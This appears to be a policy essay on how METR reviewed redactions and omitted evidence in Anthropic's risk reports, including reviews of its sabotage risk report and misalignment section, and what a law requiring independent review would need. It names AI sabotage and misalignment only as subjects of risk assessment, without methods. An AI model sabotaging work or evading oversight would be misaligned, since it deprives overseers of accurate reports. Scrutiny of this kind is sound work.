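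Only one group of redactions was material. It hid details that part of Anthropic's argument depended on, namely how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it had used for one model than for an earlier one, and how two later models differed. METR thought Anthropic was right to hide these details but recommended summarising them. In the final version, Anthropic described the kind of evidence it had shown METR. This was a good compromise because readers learned what the argument was based on without rivals getting the numbers. But METR could not directly verify the compute estimates, so its review is weak evidence that they were accurate.

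### Five redactions in March 2026

METR (2026) published two versions of its next review on March 12 because Anthropic had revised its report after reading the first. The later version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, examines five redactions, each marked with a footnote.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. This makes little difference under Anthropic's current rules, which put "other confidential business information" under the same heading. It could matter more in California, where the law lets a company redact trade secrets but doesn't mention other commercially sensitive information.

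The fifth label was "public safety reasons". METR would have written "public safety and operational security reasons", so readers would have known that the passage also concerned the security of Anthropic's operations.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage, which it did not identify, with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

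Four of these five redactions protected Anthropic's business, and only one was meant to keep information from people who might do harm. If other developers redact in similar proportions, a law that required checks only on claims about public safety would leave most of their redactions unchecked.

### Evidence left out of the report

A reviewer who compares the private and public versions of a report can't find evidence that is missing from both. For the March review, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not judge whether the answers belonged in the report. The answers led METR to drop two minor objections and downgrade a more serious one. For one of these objections, readers learn only that Anthropic explained what caused a change in its model.

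The problem was larger in METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The section METR reviewed contained no redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the details of a survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this material out.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It called the evidence in the report inadequate. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative, which a reviewer who looked only at redactions would not have noticed.

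The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also doesn't cover evidence that is left out of a report from the start. It requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A report meets the second if its redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. If Anthropic never puts the evidence in the report, there is nothing to redact, so the report can't count as significantly redacted, however little readers can learn from it.

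Anthropic's leaders also decide whether a report is significantly redacted. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can each make that judgement. The trust can also request an outside review of any risk report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and can raise concerns if they think the public version hides too much. This internal check is useful, but it depends on employees being willing to criticise their employer.

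According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of its August 2026 risk report with internal documents and look for omissions and excessive redactions. The model wrote that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment and could have published an abstract version instead. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but its criticism gives outsiders a specific omission to ask about.

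### Who controls the reviewer's text

METR signed a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic reads METR's reviews before publication. In 2025, METR considered this reasonable because the material was sensitive, and it had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the reviews for confidential information rather than approve their conclusions.

In 2026 Anthropic also had the right to block publication of the March and May reviews entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had the same right in October, and added that they expected different terms for future work. Anthropic let all three reviews appear. During the March and May reviews, METR was free to say publicly that it was working on them, so people might have noticed if one had never come out. But a reviewer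 who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to be gentle, even if the company never uses that power.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with different terms again. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact their non-public information, and could leave silently before approving any of it for publication. They could not veto the final report.

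In November, Anthropic used its right to redact far more heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent more than eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

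| Review | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | To check it before publication | Nothing |
| **March 2026** | To redact or veto it | METR made one minor point less revealing |
| **May 2026** | To redact or veto it | No redactions |
| **October 2026** | To redact or veto it | Minor wording and clarifications |
| **November 2026 assessment** | To redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

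Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information protects Anthropic from competition, though someone who worries about an AI race could sincerely believe that helping rivals move faster is dangerous. Neither motive concerns jailbreaks or other attacks, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

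Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. He also describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differ. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

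METR read the private version of the report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had some basis for writing "less than two", since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of the policy's test for a "highly capable" model, and so for compulsory outside review.

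### Can a reviewer stand in for the public?

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

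This argument is somewhat persuasive. Few members of the public could judge an estimate of effective compute even if they had it. In its reviews, METR also disclosed facts that Anthropic's reports had left out, such as the miscounted survey answer and how close the acceleration figure was to two. Preparing for a review can also expose mistakes. In August 2026, while collecting test transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its own search for cybersecurity incidents had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident.

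The main objection is that METR depends on companies for continued access. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the four-company pilot, and one reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". In the pilot, METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

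Refusing payment only partly solves this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR also can't study unreleased models or internal records without a company's permission, and that permission is valuable to an organisation that evaluates AI.

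METR's record doesn't settle the argument. In the two reviews where it applied the four criteria, METR did not call for Anthropic to restore a whole passage. Anthropic may have redacted sensibly, or METR may have been lenient, and readers can't tell which without seeing the passages. But METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disclosed the heavy redactions in November, which a reviewer that only wanted to please the company would have avoided.

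An outside reviewer can check narrow points on the public's behalf fairly well, such as whether the company marked every redaction and whether each label is accurate. It is less able to stand in for the public in deciding whether the public has enough information to judge the risk. People can reasonably disagree about that, and one organisation chosen by the company shouldn't settle it for everyone.

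### What a law would need

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but this pledge is weaker than a legal duty. Illinois's yearly audits and California's proposed monitors come closest to legally requiring an outside check on redactions, though Illinois's auditors won't have to publish an opinion on each redaction.

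A public body should assign the reviewer, or at least choose from a list of qualified organisations and rotate them. Anthropic already has sensible rules on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. But Anthropic still selects the reviewer, with the trust's approval. The law should also give reviewers a right of access, so that a company can't respond to criticism by ending the relationship.

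Donations can't be expected to cover reviews of every developer, so developers could pay a fee into a public fund, which would pay reviewers the same amount whatever they concluded. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, but checking five redacted passages would take much less work.

A reviewer who reads classified results, such as those from tests involving nuclear weapons, would need a security clearance. For everything else, a background check and a penalty for leaks should be enough. If the law required a clearance for every review, the government could exclude a critic by refusing to grant one.

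The reviewer should have to publish a finding on every redaction, including whether the stated reason is accurate and whether the company's conclusions depend on the redacted text. It should also have to say when important evidence is missing from both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. With this duty, the reviewer could not quietly accept a doubtful redaction to protect its relationship with the company.

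The company should not have a veto over the review. It should get a short period, perhaps ten working days, to identify confidential details in the draft and ask the reviewer to remove them. It could not ask the reviewer to remove opinions, and an official would settle disputes. The reviewer would mark anything removed. Anthropic has already accepted much of this in principle, since its own policy lets formal reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about the company's conduct.

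The review could happen after publication, as in Hattingh's proposal. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days, which would be a reasonable deadline for a law too. If the reviewer found a redaction unnecessary, the attorney general would have a specific passage to investigate and an expert who had read it.
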